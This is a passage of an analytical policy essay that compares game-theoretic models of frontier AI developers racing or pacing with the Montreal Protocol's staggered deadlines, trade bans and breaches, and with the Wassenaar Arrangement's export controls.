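With two developers, each knows that the other will respond to what it does. A third makes this less certain. Gan (2026), in *Prizes, Shared Hazard, and the Speed of Frontier AI*, studies companies that each choose what share of their computing power to spend on making models more capable. They do so during a "takeoff" that begins when AI automates machine-learning engineering and ends when it surpasses human scientists in every field. Gan takes from a published scenario the assumption that three racing companies finish in 18 months with a 75% chance of catastrophe, and works out the other cases:

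| Companies | Length of takeoff | Chance of catastrophe |
|---|---|---|
| Two, racing | 27.7 months | 53% |
| Three, racing | 18 months | 75% |
| Four or five, racing | 14.6 months | 81% |
| Any number, under a common rule | 69 months | 6% |

The common rule sets the speed that is best for the companies as a group, counting only their own interests. Under it, they would accept another month of delay if that lowered the cumulative hazard by 0.25 percentage points. If three companies were racing, each would need a reduction of 8.3 points to accept the same delay. Of these, 0.25 comes from impatience and 0.5 from ignoring the harm to the other two companies. The remaining 7.5 comes from the hope of winning the market, which is therefore the main reason companies race in this model.

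Gan also works out how rivals respond when one company slows down slightly. They slow down too if the prize for winning is more than N(N − 2) times what each company will have whether or not it wins, where N is the number of companies. That multiple is 0 for two companies, 3 for three and 8 for four. So if there are two companies, the other one always slows down too, but if there are four, the other three speed up unless the prize is above that threshold.

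In Gan's model, however, companies choose one speed for the whole period, so they cannot promise to slow down only while others do. This partly explains why the results are gloomier than those of an earlier model in *Racing to Ruin* (Fudenberg and Koh, 2026). When companies can respond to each other, a larger group may still manage to stop. *Racing to Ruin* shows that if everyone sees immediately when a developer stops for good, the race ends by a definite point, because a developer that stops there knows that the others will see it and stop in turn. The argument works for any number of developers, but all of them must be watching and rational.

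### A known threshold and free safety research

*Cooperating Against Catastrophe* assumes that everyone knows where the safety threshold is. Nobody knows where it is for real AI systems, and Barrett and Dannenberg's laboratory groups cooperated badly when they were unsure of a threshold. *Racing to Ruin* is closer to this uncertainty because every step forward carries some chance of disaster, as if the developers might cross an unseen line. No speed is safe, so they can avoid the risk only by stopping. If news of a stop travels slowly enough, both may race until disaster strikes, since a developer that stopped alone would lose ground for too long before its rival followed. The two developers still agree on the odds, though, while real ones could disagree about whether they have already passed the danger point.

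The threshold also rises at the same speed, g, whatever the developers do, and the outcome depends heavily on that speed. At g = 0.8 the cutoffs fall to 0.2 and 0.4, so a hazard of 0.9 is enough to rule out all-out racing. As g approaches zero, the cutoffs rise towards 1 and 2, and permanent pacing fails at the same hazard because pacing then means almost stopping and the developers give up too much growth. Progress in safety research therefore makes an agreement to slow down easier to keep, because it raises the speed that the agreement allows.

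Each developer would like the other to pay for that research, though. Safety research can also encourage racing by making it less dangerous. In Gan's model of competing companies, raising every company's safety share from 5% to 25% of its computing power lowers the chance of catastrophe from 75% to 54%. But the companies also raise the share they spend on capabilities from 50% to 75%, because the danger holds them back less. Similarly, by Fudenberg and Koh's cutoffs, permanent pacing is no longer an equilibrium if better safeguards cut the hazard above the threshold from 0.6 to 0.4. The world may still be safer than it was, even though the agreement won't last.

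The White House Accord on Super Intelligence, which six AI and chip companies signed in September 2026, provides for safety controls and audits but does not limit the speed of development. In Gan's model, the accord can reduce the danger through better safety work, but it gives no company a reason to slow down.

### Disagreement about the danger

Fudenberg and Koh's two developers estimate the same hazard. Suppose instead that one puts it at 0.9 and the other at 0.3, with everything else unchanged. The sceptic values pacing at 0.4 and racing at 0.435, so it races whatever its rival does. Given that, the worried developer does better by its own estimate to race too, even though it expects the race to end badly. If the worried developer put the hazard above 1 and had a lead, it would slow down, but only until the sceptic caught up and pushed the frontier past the threshold.

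A smaller disagreement is easier to manage. If the sceptic's estimate is 0.6, both developers prefer pacing, but the sceptic will cheat unless the other can detect it within 0.09 time units. The worried developer will keep its promise even if detection takes up to 0.61 time units. Inspectors should therefore watch most closely the developer that sees the least danger. If the sceptic's estimate is below 0.5, no inspection is fast enough, and only evidence that changes the sceptic's mind, or an outside reward or penalty, can help.

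A developer may also be unsure what its rival believes. *Racing to Ruin* includes a "crazy type" of firm that never stops, and a firm that saw no danger would behave the same way. In the paper's example, the hazard is twice what a firm gains by advancing alone, so firms need little trust in each other to stop. If news of a stop takes two time units to arrive on average, the paper's formulas imply that every equilibrium is a race when each firm sees less than about a 9% chance that the other would ever stop. Between 9% and 17%, the two might stop at once or race forever. Above 17%, the chance that two willing firms race forever shrinks quickly as trust grows.

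Faster detection doesn't always help in this model. If each firm sees only an 8% chance that the other is willing to stop, both might still stop together when news takes three time units to arrive. When it takes one unit, each prefers to keep racing until it has proof that the other has stopped, so neither stops first. Stopping first is worthwhile only when the delay falls below about 0.6 units.

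Developers might not slow down together even if they agree that the danger is severe. *Strategic Preemption Under Shared Catastrophic Risk* (2025) argues that they will race however large the catastrophe is, because it would hit winners and losers alike and so doesn't affect each one's decision. In Fudenberg and Koh's model, this is true of a developer that is level with a rival that always races, because the rival would advance the frontier just as fast if the developer paused. But a leader can lower the risk by pausing for as long as it stays ahead, and a developer whose rival responds to its choices can lower it for longer. The argument therefore holds best in a crowded field with no clear leader.

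Bueno de Mesquita, Dziuda and Polborn (2026) find in *The AGI Race and Existential Risk* that firms race to build human-level AI once their number passes a threshold, even though they expect success to leave them worse off on average. Each would suffer in a catastrophe whether it took part or not, so it may as well try to win. UChicago Harris (2026), the policy school where two of the three work, adds that such firms may sincerely want rules that bind all of them. A company that warns of disaster while racing could therefore believe its own warnings.

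A behavioral experiment also suggests that people respond to more than danger. In *Falling Behind Drives Unsafe Development in an Idealised AI Race Experiment* (2026), pairs of participants repeatedly chose between safe and unsafe development. Unsafe development was faster and paid more immediately, but it built up a risk that could reach 10%, 60% or 90%, depending on the group. The study traces unsafe choices to early momentum, the opponent's behavior, the fear of falling behind and attitudes to risk. But participants' choices put only themselves at risk, so the experiment can't show how people behave when one player's recklessness endangers both.

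Rivals can also be unsure of each other's capabilities, even when they agree about the danger. *Uncertainty, Information, and Risk in International Technology Races* (Emery-Xu, Park and Trager, 2023) extends Armstrong and colleagues' model so that the stronger state doesn't always win. Two states compete less when they learn that their capabilities are far apart, but cut safety to get ahead when they learn that they are close. On balance, openness about capabilities lowers the risk unless a small advantage in performance nearly settles who wins. In one of the paper's examples, openness becomes more dangerous than uncertainty once an advantage of 0.1, on a capability scale from 0 to 1.44, gives a state about a 65% chance of winning.

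Learning about a rival's progress can slow a race or speed it up, and the Cold War has examples of both. In the late 1950s the United States believed that it was far behind the Soviet Union in long-range missiles and built them rapidly. By 1961 it had 40 and had learned that the Soviet Union had four. Better information might have prevented some of that buildup. But when the Soviet Union launched Sputnik in 1957, the United States learned that its rival was further along than it had thought, and then gave priority to its own delayed satellite project. Inspectors of a pacing agreement might avoid setting off a race in this way if they reported only whether each developer was keeping to the agreed speed, and not the details of its capabilities.

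## How did the Montreal Protocol hold countries that moved at different speeds?

The Montreal Protocol gave rich and poor countries different deadlines for giving up the same chemicals. Twenty-four countries and the European Community signed it on September 16, 1987, and it now has 198 parties. The Ozone Secretariat, the treaty's permanent staff, reports that the parties have phased out 99.5% of ozone-depleting substances. This record needs explaining because Barrett's models predict that agreements like this will either stay small or require very little.

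### An uneven start

Chlorofluorocarbons, or CFCs, are stable gases that manufacturers once used in refrigerators, foams and aerosol sprays. They last long enough to drift up to the ozone layer, which shields the ground from most of the sun's harmful ultraviolet light. Ultraviolet light there splits them and frees chlorine, and one chlorine atom can destroy thousands of ozone molecules. The chemists Mario Molina and Sherwood Rowland described this process in 1974. A thinner ozone layer causes more skin cancer and cataracts, no matter which country released the gases.

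The United States banned CFCs in most aerosol sprays in 1978, and Canada, Sweden and Norway took similar steps around the same time. In 1980, the European Community agreed to cut its aerosol use by 30% from the 1976 level and to add no production capacity. The capacity limit restrained production very little because European factories already had so much spare capacity. *Comment on Of Montreal and Kyoto* (Orszag and Dinan, 2008) describes the United States as a strong and early supporter of controls and Britain as significantly more reluctant.

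In September 1986 the American CFC industry's lobby group came out in favor of international limits. DuPont, the world's largest CFC producer, had resisted further rules and had cut back its search for substitutes in the early 1980s, when new regulation looked unlikely. In 1985 British scientists reported that the ozone over Antarctica was thinning drastically every spring, and tighter American rules became likely whatever other countries did. The industry changed its position because rules that bound only American producers would have helped their European competitors. Members of Congress also introduced bills to restrict imports from countries without comparable controls. Without a treaty, foreign exporters might then have faced American trade barriers.

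The United States therefore entered the talks with a domestic law in place and the support of most of its industry. The Foreign Service Journal (2010) argues that climate negotiators should learn from this, because American administrations usually fail when they try to develop domestic policy through international negotiations.

### Baselines, freezes and percentage steps

The treaty controls quantities that factories and customs services can measure. It weights each chemical by the damage it does, so a tonne of CFC-11 counts as one tonne and a tonne of halon-1301, a firefighting gas, counts as ten. A country's consumption is its weighted production plus imports minus exports. The treaty limits production and consumption separately.

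Each limit is a percentage of a country's baseline, the amount it produced or consumed in an earlier period. A freeze holds the country at its baseline, and later steps lower the limit. A developing country that consumed an average of 1,000 tonnes of CFCs a year in its baseline period could consume 1,000 tonnes a year from mid-1999, 500 from 2005, 150 from 2007 and none from 2010.

The original text, in the Foreign and Commonwealth Office's *Montreal Protocol on Substances that Deplete the Ozone Layer* (1990), asked for much less than the final schedule in the Ozone Secretariat's *Annex A*:

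| CFC limit | Developed, 1987 text | Developed, final | Developing, 1987 text | Developing, final |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Baseline | 1986 | 1986 | 1995–97 average | 1995–97 average |
| Freeze | July 1989 | July 1989 | July 1999 | July 1999 |
| 20% cut | July 1993 | – | July 2003 | – |
| 50% cut | July 1998 | – | July 2008 | January 2005 |
| 75% cut | – | January 1994 | – | – |
| 85% cut | – | – | – | January 2007 |
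| Full phase-out | – | January 1996 | – | January 2010 |

Developing countries had a ten-year grace period, but the final column shows their phase-out 14 years after that of developed countries. The gap is longer because the parties tightened the schedule twice. In London in 1990 they agreed that developed countries would stop using CFCs by 2000, and in Copenhagen in 1992 they moved that date to 1996. The Ozone Secretariat's *Article 5* counts the developing countries' ten years from the London schedule, which gives 2010. Developed countries could therefore speed up without requiring developing countries to keep pace, although the gap between the groups grew.

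A developing country qualified for the delay if it consumed less than 0.3 kilograms of the original listed chemicals per person a year. China and India had about 1.9 billion people between them in 1987, so the ceiling would have let them consume some 570,000 tonnes a year, about half of what the whole world was using. If both had reached the ceiling, they would have offset much of the developed countries' cuts.

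To keep developing countries from building new factories to meet their needs during the grace period, the treaty also let producers in developed countries make a limited extra amount for them. Existing plants could supply developing countries for a while and then close. The current text, *1987 Montreal Protocol on Substances that Deplete the Ozone Layer* (1987), cuts the allowance for this extra production to 80% of its 1995–97 level in 2003, 50% in 2005, 15% in 2007 and nothing in 2010.

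One clause was a concession tailored to the Soviet Union, which needed it because of its five-year plan. The clause let a developed country add the output of CFC plants already under construction to its 1986 baseline, if its legislation had provided for the plants before 1987. They had to be finished by the end of 1990, and national consumption had to stay below 0.5 kilograms per person.

When a treaty sets limits from a baseline, a country that expects the treaty can gain by polluting more beforehand. *Production of Chlorofluorocarbons in Anticipation of the Montreal Protocol* (Auffhammer, Morzuch and Stranlund, 2003) looked for this by modelling CFC production as a game between the United States and the rest of the world. It found that the two sides behaved differently, and that the net effect was to raise world production before the talks. The 1995–97 baseline for developing countries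 created a similar incentive after the treaty was in force, though the per-person ceiling limited it.

### Four timetables for HFCs

Many manufacturers replaced CFCs with hydrofluorocarbons, or HFCs, which don't destroy ozone but trap a great deal of heat. The parties agreed in Kigali in 2016 to reduce them too. This time they split both the developed and the developing countries into two groups, as the Ozone Secretariat's *Annex F* sets out:

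| Group | Years for the HFC baseline | Freeze | First cut | Last step |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Most developed countries | 2011–13 | None | 10% in 2019 | 85% in 2036 |
| Russia, Belarus, Kazakhstan, Tajikistan and Uzbekistan | 2011–13 | None | 5% in 2020 | 85% in 2036 |
| Most developing countries | 2020–22 | 2024 | 10% in 2029 | 80% in 2045 |
| Ten countries, including India, Pakistan, Iran and Saudi Arabia | 2024–26 | 2028 | 10% in 2032 | 85% in 2047 |

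The ten countries in the last row have hot climates, where some substitutes work less well. They face their first cut 13 years after most developed countries did.

The first obligation for developing countries is called a freeze, but it leaves room for their HFC use to grow. The freeze is set at a baseline equal to their average HFC use plus 65% of their baseline for HCFCs, an older and less damaging replacement for CFCs that they are also phasing out. If a country averaged 10 million tonnes of HFCs and had an HCFC baseline of 10 million, both measured by their warming effect, its limit would be 16.5 million tonnes, 65% above its average HFC use.

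According to the Ozone Secretariat's *The Kigali Amendment* (2026), world production and consumption of HFCs peaked in 2023 and fell in 2024. A July 2026 draft by the Secretariat adds that all but one of the developed countries met their first targets, and that use in developing countries peaked in 2022, well before they had to make any cuts. The draft calls this a significant achievement, and it may be one, but stockpiling could also explain the 2022 peak. That was the last baseline year for most of these countries, when every tonne imported still raised the national allowance. If importers stocked up then and bought less afterwards, use would have appeared to peak in the same year. For India and the other countries in the last group, the final baseline year ends this month.

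### The entry threshold and the trade ban

The Protocol could take effect on January 1, 1989 only if at least 11 parties had ratified it and they accounted for at least two-thirds of world consumption in 1986. Countries with more than a third of consumption between them could therefore block it. The treaty's list of ratifications suggests that the consumption requirement was harder to meet. Sixteen parties had ratified by the end of November 1988, including the United States, Japan and the Soviet Union, but the European Community, one of the two largest consumers, had not. The Community and seven of its member states ratified together on December 16. The treaty had 30 ratifications by the end of the year and took effect on time.

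A threshold based on countries' weight, such as their share of consumption, protects early ratifiers better than one based on their number. Eleven small consumers could not have brought the Montreal Protocol into force by themselves and been bound by it while the big producers stayed out. But for the Kigali Amendment, the parties required only 20 ratifications, with no condition about weight. By then the coalition already existed, so the first countries to ratify needed less protection.

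Countries that stayed out of the Protocol faced trade restrictions. The Ozone Secretariat's *Article 4* required members to stop importing the original listed chemicals from outsiders from 1990 and to stop exporting to them from 1993. Members also had to ban imports of listed products that contained the chemicals, such as refrigerators, and consider banning goods made with the chemicals but not containing them. They could not subsidise exports that would help an outsider produce the chemicals. From 1993, they also could no longer subtract exports to outsiders when calculating their own consumption. A member that made 100 tonnes and exported 30 was counted as consuming 70 tonnes if the buyer was another member, but 100 if the buyer was an outsider.

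Two details made the ban more effective. First, the parties could exempt an outsider that followed the rules and reported its data. This made the ban easier to defend as environmental policy, because it punished behavior rather than refusal to sign. Second, a country counted as an outsider separately for each chemical. If it had joined the original treaty but refused an amendment adding a new substance, members treated it as an outsider for that substance. This prevented a country from joining early, enjoying the trade and then declining every later obligation.

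Joining late did little to reduce a country's obligations. Under the 1987 text, a late joiner immediately took on every obligation that then applied to the founding members, unless it qualified for the delay granted to developing countries. A developed country that joined in 1995 would have started with a 75% cut. The treaty also allowed no reservations, so countries could not sign it and exempt themselves from the parts they disliked.

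The Kigali Amendment's ban on trading HFCs with countries outside it starts only in 2033, but 176 of the 198 parties to the Montreal Protocol had already ratified the amendment by mid-November 2026, according to allAfrica's *Rwanda* (2026). The 22 that had not included Algeria, Libya and Sudan. This is only weak evidence that penalties are unnecessary, because some of the 176 may have ratified with the later ban in mind, and money for the transition and thirty years of cooperation also gave countries good reasons to join.

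### Paying for the followers

The original treaty promised developing countries help with substitutes but created no fund to pay for it. China and India stayed out. In London in 1990, the parties agreed to set up the Multilateral Fund, which developed countries pay into and developing countries draw on. China joined the treaty in 1991 and India in 1992. This sequence fits Barrett's point that payments work best alongside penalties, because the trade ban was already in place.

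The Montreal Protocol's Multilateral Fund has been small for a treaty that changed how the world makes refrigerators. The Fund's *Pioneering environmental change* reports that by 2025 donors had pledged $5.14 billion since 1991, and the Fund had approved $4.49 billion in spending and paid out $3.90 billion. According to the Fund's list of its three-year budgets, they started at $160 million for 1991–93, stayed at around half a billion for three decades and then jumped to $965 million for 2024–26.

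The payments are also part of the legal bargain. Article 5 states that developing countries' capacity to meet their obligations will depend on the money and technology they receive. A country that cannot comply because the help was inadequate may notify the Secretariat, and the other parties then cannot start proceedings against it until they have met and considered the case. This is close to a conditional commitment, but the condition is the leaders' payment rather than their restraint. It gives the followers some protection against leaders who grant a long delay and then fail to pay.

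That protection may matter soon. During the talks in Kigali in November 2026, allAfrica reported that an expert panel had estimated the Fund would need between $1.23 billion and $1.69 billion for 2027–29. The parties settled on $695 million, of which only $360 million is new money. The total is 57% of the panel's lowest figure and 28% below the previous budget, though the Ozone Secretariat calls it adequate.

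### Tightening the terms without starting again

Most treaties change only when each member ratifies the change, which can take years and leaves some members on the old terms. The Protocol has a faster route for chemicals it already covers. The parties must first try to agree by consensus, but if that fails, a two-thirds majority can vote to cut further or sooner. The decision binds every party six months after the official notice, including those that voted against it.

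The parties used this procedure to replace a 50% cut in CFCs due in 1998 with a full phase-out by 1996. They based the change on expert assessments, which the treaty required at least every four years, so new scientific findings could regularly inform the schedule. Adding a new substance requires an amendment, which binds only the countries that ratify it.

In the 1987 text, the two-thirds majority needed to pass a vote had to represent at least half of the members' consumption, which gave the largest consumers most of the power. Developing countries consumed little when the treaty began, so this rule gave them little protection against deadlines they could not meet. The current text instead requires a majority of the developing countries and a majority of the developed countries. Developing countries now have a veto as a group, which made it safer for them to join but made the controls harder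 to tighten.

The 1987 text also discouraged backsliding by making its 50% cut in CFCs the default. The cut would take effect unless two-thirds of the parties, representing two-thirds of consumption, voted to stop it, so a government that wanted to keep its CFCs had to assemble that majority.

### Did one ratification lead to the next?

Almost half of the first 30 ratifications arrived in December 1988. The governments faced the same deadline, and the European ones had planned to act together, but governments may also have encouraged one another. In *Estimating Strategic Models of International Treaty Formation*, Wagner (2016) tries to separate these influences by modeling governments that decide in each period whether to join, as the benefit of membership grows. Without influence from others, each government would join when its own benefit became large enough.

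Other countries' decisions can move that date earlier or later. If most of a country's trading partners have joined, a trade ban makes staying out more expensive, so the country joins sooner. Economists call such decisions strategic complements. But if other countries are already repairing the ozone layer, the country may prefer to free-ride and join later, which makes the decisions strategic substitutes. Wagner estimates the direction and size of this influence from the dates on which countries ratified, and applies the method to the Montreal Protocol, European trade agreements and German investment treaties.

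For the ozone treaty, the study found that ratification by some countries encouraged others to ratify, as one would expect if the trade penalties had turned free-riding into a coordination game. An earlier version of the study, which covered only the Protocol, was titled *Estimating Strategic Complementarities in a Dynamic Game of Timing*. However, the method infers influence from one set of ratification dates. News that reached every government at once, such as a worse ozone hole, could also have led countries to ratify around the same time, so the conclusion depends on how well the model accounts for what governments had in common.

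### Breaches and how long they lasted

The Protocol has had several serious breaches, and the parties found out about them in very different ways.

| Breach | When it began | When others knew | When it ended |
|---|---|---|---|
| Russia and some neighbours miss the CFC phase-out | January 1996 | May 1995, from the governments themselves | End of 2000 in Russia |
| Traders smuggle CFCs into developed countries | Early to mid-1990s | Mid-1990s | Shrank over the following decade |
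| Factories make CFC-11 after the global ban | About 2012 | May 2018; main source located in May 2019 | Largely by 2019 |

In May 1995, Russia, Ukraine, Belarus, Poland and Bulgaria told the other parties that they would have trouble meeting the January 1996 deadline. Their economies had collapsed, and they could not draw on the Multilateral Fund because they counted as developed countries. The treaty has a committee for such cases, which can recommend help, a formal warning or a suspension of treaty rights. It mostly recommended help. The Global Environment Facility, a separate international fund, paid for conversion projects, and the parties asked Russia for better data and limited its CFC exports over its objections. Donor countries then helped pay to close the Russian plants, which stopped production at the end of 2000.

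The governments reported their noncompliance before it began, but correcting it still took five years. They probably spoke up early because they expected assistance as well as blame. A harsher system might have led to a quicker correction, or it might have discouraged them from reporting the problem.

Smuggling was a side effect of the grace period. From 1996, firms in developed countries could no longer buy newly made CFCs for most uses, while producers in developing countries and Russia could still make them legally. Millions of old air conditioners needed refilling, and trade in recycled CFCs remained legal, so smugglers labelled new gas as recycled. American customs officers were seizing illegal shipments by the mid-1990s. In 1997 the parties agreed to require licences to import or export new and recycled chemicals. They also banned exports of recycled gas by any country that had missed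 its phase-out deadline. The price gap between the two groups of countries lasted until the developing countries' deadline in 2010, though demand fell as the old equipment wore out.

The CFC-11 case is the closest to a secret defection. In *An unexpected and persistent increase in global emissions of ozone-depleting CFC-11* (2018), Stephen Montzka and colleagues used air samples from remote stations around the world. The concentration of the gas had fallen steadily from 2002 to 2012, and then the decline slowed by about half. They estimated that annual emissions had risen by about 13,000 tonnes, or 25%, although countries had reported almost no production since 2006. Changes in air circulation might have explained up to half of that increase.

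In *Increase in CFC-11 emissions from eastern China based on atmospheric observations*, Matthew Rigby and colleagues (2019) used frequent measurements from stations in South Korea and Japan to trace at least 40% to 60% of the global rise in CFC-11 emissions to eastern China. Emissions there were about 7,000 tonnes a year higher in 2014–17 than in 2008–12, with most of the increase around the provinces of Shandong and Hebei. The Environmental Investigation Agency, a campaign group, had found Chinese foam manufacturers who admitted to using the gas because it was cheaper. China responded with inspections and plant closures.

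Global CFC-11 emissions fell by 18,000 tonnes between 2018 and 2019, to about 52,000 tonnes (Montzka et al., 2021). *A decline in emissions of CFC-11 and related chemicals from eastern China* (Park et al., 2021) found that the region's CFC-11 emissions were 10,000 tonnes a year lower in 2019 than in 2014–17. Emissions of chemicals associated with making CFC-11 had dropped a year or two earlier, which suggests that production was already declining in 2017 and 2018, around the time of the discovery.

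The rise in emissions was first reported in print more than five years after it began, and finding the main source took another year. Emissions returned to their earlier level about seven years after they had begun to rise. Some of the illegal gas remains in foam and will leak out for decades. Park and colleagues estimate the amount added in eastern China at up to 112,000 tonnes.

The rest of the 2012 increase remains unexplained because there are too few monitoring stations near many of its possible sources. In November 2026, eight years after the discovery, the parties again discussed adding stations but could not agree on how host countries would run them. They also discussed HFC-23, a powerful greenhouse gas that escapes when factories make some other refrigerants. Since 2020, parties to the relevant rule have had to destroy it as far as practicable. The Ozone Secretariat describes a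 continuing gap between the emissions countries report and the larger amounts found in the atmosphere. The parties encouraged members to share measurements voluntarily and asked for more analysis. They are thus better at correcting a breach once they know who is responsible than at funding the work to identify who is responsible.

### Was it just an easy problem?

The Protocol may have succeeded because the United States, its most important member, had little reason to free-ride. Barrett and the legal scholar Cass Sunstein both make this argument. *Of Montreal and Kyoto* (Sunstein, 2007) contrasts the Senate's unanimous approval of the ozone treaty with its 95–0 vote against the terms of the Kyoto Protocol on climate change. In the summary of a shorter version, Sunstein concludes that the United States will not join a climate treaty until the perceived costs and benefits improve significantly.

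Both use figures from the US Environmental Protection Agency, which estimated that the CFC cuts would cost the United States $21 billion. It put the benefits, mainly from avoided deaths from skin cancer, at $1,363 billion (65 times the cost) if the United States acted alone and $3,575 billion if other countries joined in. DuPont and other large chemical companies could also expect to earn more from selling substitutes than from CFCs, which any competent chemical firm could make.

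I̶f̶ the figures were the whole story, though, the United States should have banned nearly all CFCs by itself, and it did not.

From 1978 to 1987 the United States regulated little beyond aerosols, and American producers opposed rules that would apply only to them. In fairness to Sunstein, the estimate dates from the end of that period and reflects what scientists had learned by then. But even by the agency's estimate, about 60% of the possible gain depended on other countries.

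The objection explains why the United States led, but not why other countries followed. European governments had been content with modest limits until 1987, and China and India joined only once they were offered money and faced a trade ban.

The treaty also helped bring about the substitutes. In 1987 they existed for aerosols but not yet, at commercial scale, for many refrigerators and foams. Companies had little reason to develop expensive replacements while CFCs were cheap and legal, as DuPont's behavior in the early 1980s showed. Once a binding schedule guaranteed a market, they developed them quickly. But chemists had good candidates to work on, and a treaty can speed up the search for substitutes only if workable ones are possible.

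Magraw (2008) criticises Sunstein's comparison on other grounds, arguing that it underestimates how many more activities cause climate change than ozone depletion, and how much harder they are to address. The same caution applies to any comparison between ozone and AI.

### What frontier AI has in common with ozone

A few large companies in a few countries develop frontier AI, much as a few produced CFCs in the 1980s. Some of those AI companies prefer a rule that binds everyone to one that binds only them. DuPont took the same position in 1986, and the heads of several AI companies took it when they called for pacing in September 2026. AI developers also depend on advanced chips that are traded across borders, which a coalition could withhold from outsiders.

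The benefits of acting alone are much less clear for AI. No government has an estimate like the one the Environmental Protection Agency produced for ozone, and experts disagree about the danger by far more than a factor of 65. There is also no substitute that offers the same commercial and military advantages without the risk. Safety research comes closest, since in Fudenberg and Koh's model it lets developers safely advance faster, but nobody can schedule its results.

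Grace periods would also have a different effect in AI. A country that used CFCs for 14 years longer than the United States got cheaper refrigerators without making American refrigerators any worse. A close rival in AI could use the extra time to catch up, so the Protocol's delay is a reasonable model only for countries far behind the frontier.

The time it takes to catch a breach also matters. Ozone damage builds up slowly, so the world could take seven years over the CFC-11 case. If an AI developer produces a new generation of models every six months, seven years is 14 generations. CFC-11 also stays in the air for about half a century, and any country with the right instruments can measure it, but a training run leaves no comparable trace.

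Some of the treaty's legal devices would be easier to copy, because they don't depend on chemistry. Negotiators could have the agreement take effect once countries with a set share of computing power have ratified it, make late joiners accept the current terms at once, and let a qualified majority tighten the limits for everyone as the evidence changes. They would need to choose the baseline carefully, because a limit based on each country's computing power in a future year would reward whoever built the most data centers before then.

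## What happens to export controls when members act late or block each other?

Through the Wassenaar Arrangement, 42 countries coordinate their exports of arms and sensitive technology. Members agree on lists of goods to control, but each decides for itself what to sell and to whom. Any member can block a change to the lists, and a member that sells what another has refused to sell faces no penalty. Unlike the Montreal Protocol, the arrangement does not bind its members by treaty, let a two-thirds majority tighten limits for everyone, or restrict trade with outsiders.

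### From COCOM to Wassenaar

During the Cold War, the United States and its allies kept militarily useful technology from the Soviet bloc through the Coordinating Committee for Multilateral Export Controls (COCOM). A member needed the consent of all the others to sell a sensitive item to a communist country, so any one of them could block the sale. This rule worked fairly well while the members faced the same adversary.

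After the Soviet Union collapsed, COCOM's 17 members agreed in November 1993 to end it, and they closed it on March 31, 1994, according to the Wassenaar Arrangement's own history. They kept its control lists in their national laws while they negotiated a replacement. They brought in six countries that had cooperated with COCOM, including Sweden and Switzerland, and in September 1995 they welcomed Russia and four other countries from the former Soviet bloc. The first full meeting, in April 1996, stopped early because members could not reach consensus. It resumed in July, and the 33 founding members then adopted the basic document. Nine more countries have joined since, most recently India in 2017.

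The new body therefore included the main country that the old one had targeted, and under its basic document it "will not be directed against any state or group of states". China has never joined, and neither has Taiwan, which makes most of the world's most advanced chips. Every existing member must approve a new one, and Türkiye has used this rule to keep out Cyprus, the only EU country that is not a member.

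### What members owe each other

The members keep one list of weapons and another of dual-use goods, which have both civilian and military uses, such as electronics, computers, lasers and machine tools. Members promise to control everything on both lists, which in practice means a company needs a government licence to export it. The Wassenaar Arrangement's *Basic Documents* (2015) leave the decision on each licence entirely to the government concerned. SIPRI, a Swedish institute that studies arms and conflict, points out that the commitments are political rather than legal.

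Members disagree about how to use the dual-use list. According to a footnote to the basic document, Russia and Ukraine treat it as a reference list to help them choose what to control. France held the same position until 2009.

Instead of requiring members to make the same decisions, the Arrangement requires them to tell each other about some of the decisions they make:

| Dual-use goods | When a member refuses a licence | When a member grants a licence |
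|---|---|---|
| Ordinary items | It reports totals twice a year | No regular report |
| Sensitive and very sensitive items | It reports each refusal within 60 days | It reports totals twice a year, and reports within 60 days if another member refused essentially the same sale in the past three years |

Suppose that on March 1 a government refuses to let a company sell a sensitive machine tool to a buyer outside the Arrangement. It has until April 30 to tell the other members. If a second government lets one of its own companies make the same sale on June 1, it breaks no rule and has until July 31 to report the sale, by which time the buyer may have the machine. The notices are confidential, so the public cannot tell how often this happens. They also cover only exports to countries outside the Arrangement, so members did not have to report which dual-use goods they sold to Russia, a member.

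The Center for Arms Control and Non-Proliferation, a research group in Washington, notes that Wassenaar lacks COCOM's "no undercut" rule. COCOM's rule did not prevent all cheating. In the early 1980s Toshiba Machine of Japan and Kongsberg of Norway secretly helped the Soviet Union obtain equipment for milling quieter submarine propellers. But the sale was a breach, and in 1988 the US Congress punished it with a three-year ban on imports from the companies responsible. Under Wassenaar, a government that openly approves a similar sale breaches no rule, so other members have no agreed grounds for punishing it.

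### One material's route into law

A member first proposes a new control. Technical specialists from all the members discuss it during the year in an Experts Group. The plenary, held each December, makes the final decision and adopts the control if no member objects. Each government must then change its own law.

Ceramic composites, which keep their strength at very high temperatures, are a recent example. According to the Wassenaar Arrangement's *Statement Issued by the Plenary Chair on 2025 Outcomes* (2025), members updated the entry for these materials at their meeting of December 3–4, 2025. The Brussels Times' *EU tightens export controls on high-tech goods with military potential* (2026) reports that on September 14, 2026, the European Commission added composites reinforced with mullite, a heat-resistant mineral, to the EU's control list. This is probably the same item. The Council and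 the European Parliament had two months to object, so the control could not take effect before mid-November. In Britain, the Department for Business, Innovation, Science and Trade's *Notice to exporters 2026/24* (2026) gave early December 2026 as the expected date for the changes agreed in 2025. Both governments therefore needed about a year to carry out a decision they had supported.

The United States has sometimes been quicker. The Bureau of Industry and Security, the US Commerce Department agency that runs export controls, brought the December 2011 changes into American law in under seven months (*Wassenaar Arrangement 2011 Plenary Agreements Implementation*, 2012). It took less than six months for the 2014 changes (*Wassenaar Arrangement 2014 Plenary Agreements Implementation and Country Policy Amendments*, 2015) and eight months for those of December 2016 (Bureau of Industry and Security,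 2017).

During these gaps, a company in a slow country can usually export a newly listed item without a licence, while its competitor in a faster country has to apply for one. A year's delay does little harm for most materials, because the technology changes slowly. It would matter far more for frontier AI, because developers may produce two new generations of models in that time.

Even after every member has changed its laws, they can still differ in practice. Privacy International's *A guide to the Wassenaar Arrangement* emphasises how much depends on how each state interprets the lists. Officials may disagree about whether a product is covered and, if it is, whether to approve the sale.

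### Eight years to control intrusion software

In December 2013 the members agreed to control tools for "intrusion software", after researchers had found European-made spyware aimed at activists from countries such as Bahrain and Ethiopia. They defined intrusion software as software that evades a device's monitoring or defences and either takes or alters data, or makes a program carry out outside instructions. The control covered the systems that create, deliver, operate or communicate with such software, and the technology for developing it. It did not cover the software itself, because a victim who carried an infected phone across a border would then have been exporting a controlled item.

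The EU copied the new entries into its list, and they took effect on December 31, 2014. The United States proposed its own version in May 2015, and security researchers and technology companies strongly opposed it. To get a flaw fixed, a researcher often has to show the manufacturer how an attacker could exploit it, and the manufacturer may be in another country. That explanation could count as technology for developing intrusion software. A company with security staff in several countries might need a licence to discuss an attack with its own employees.

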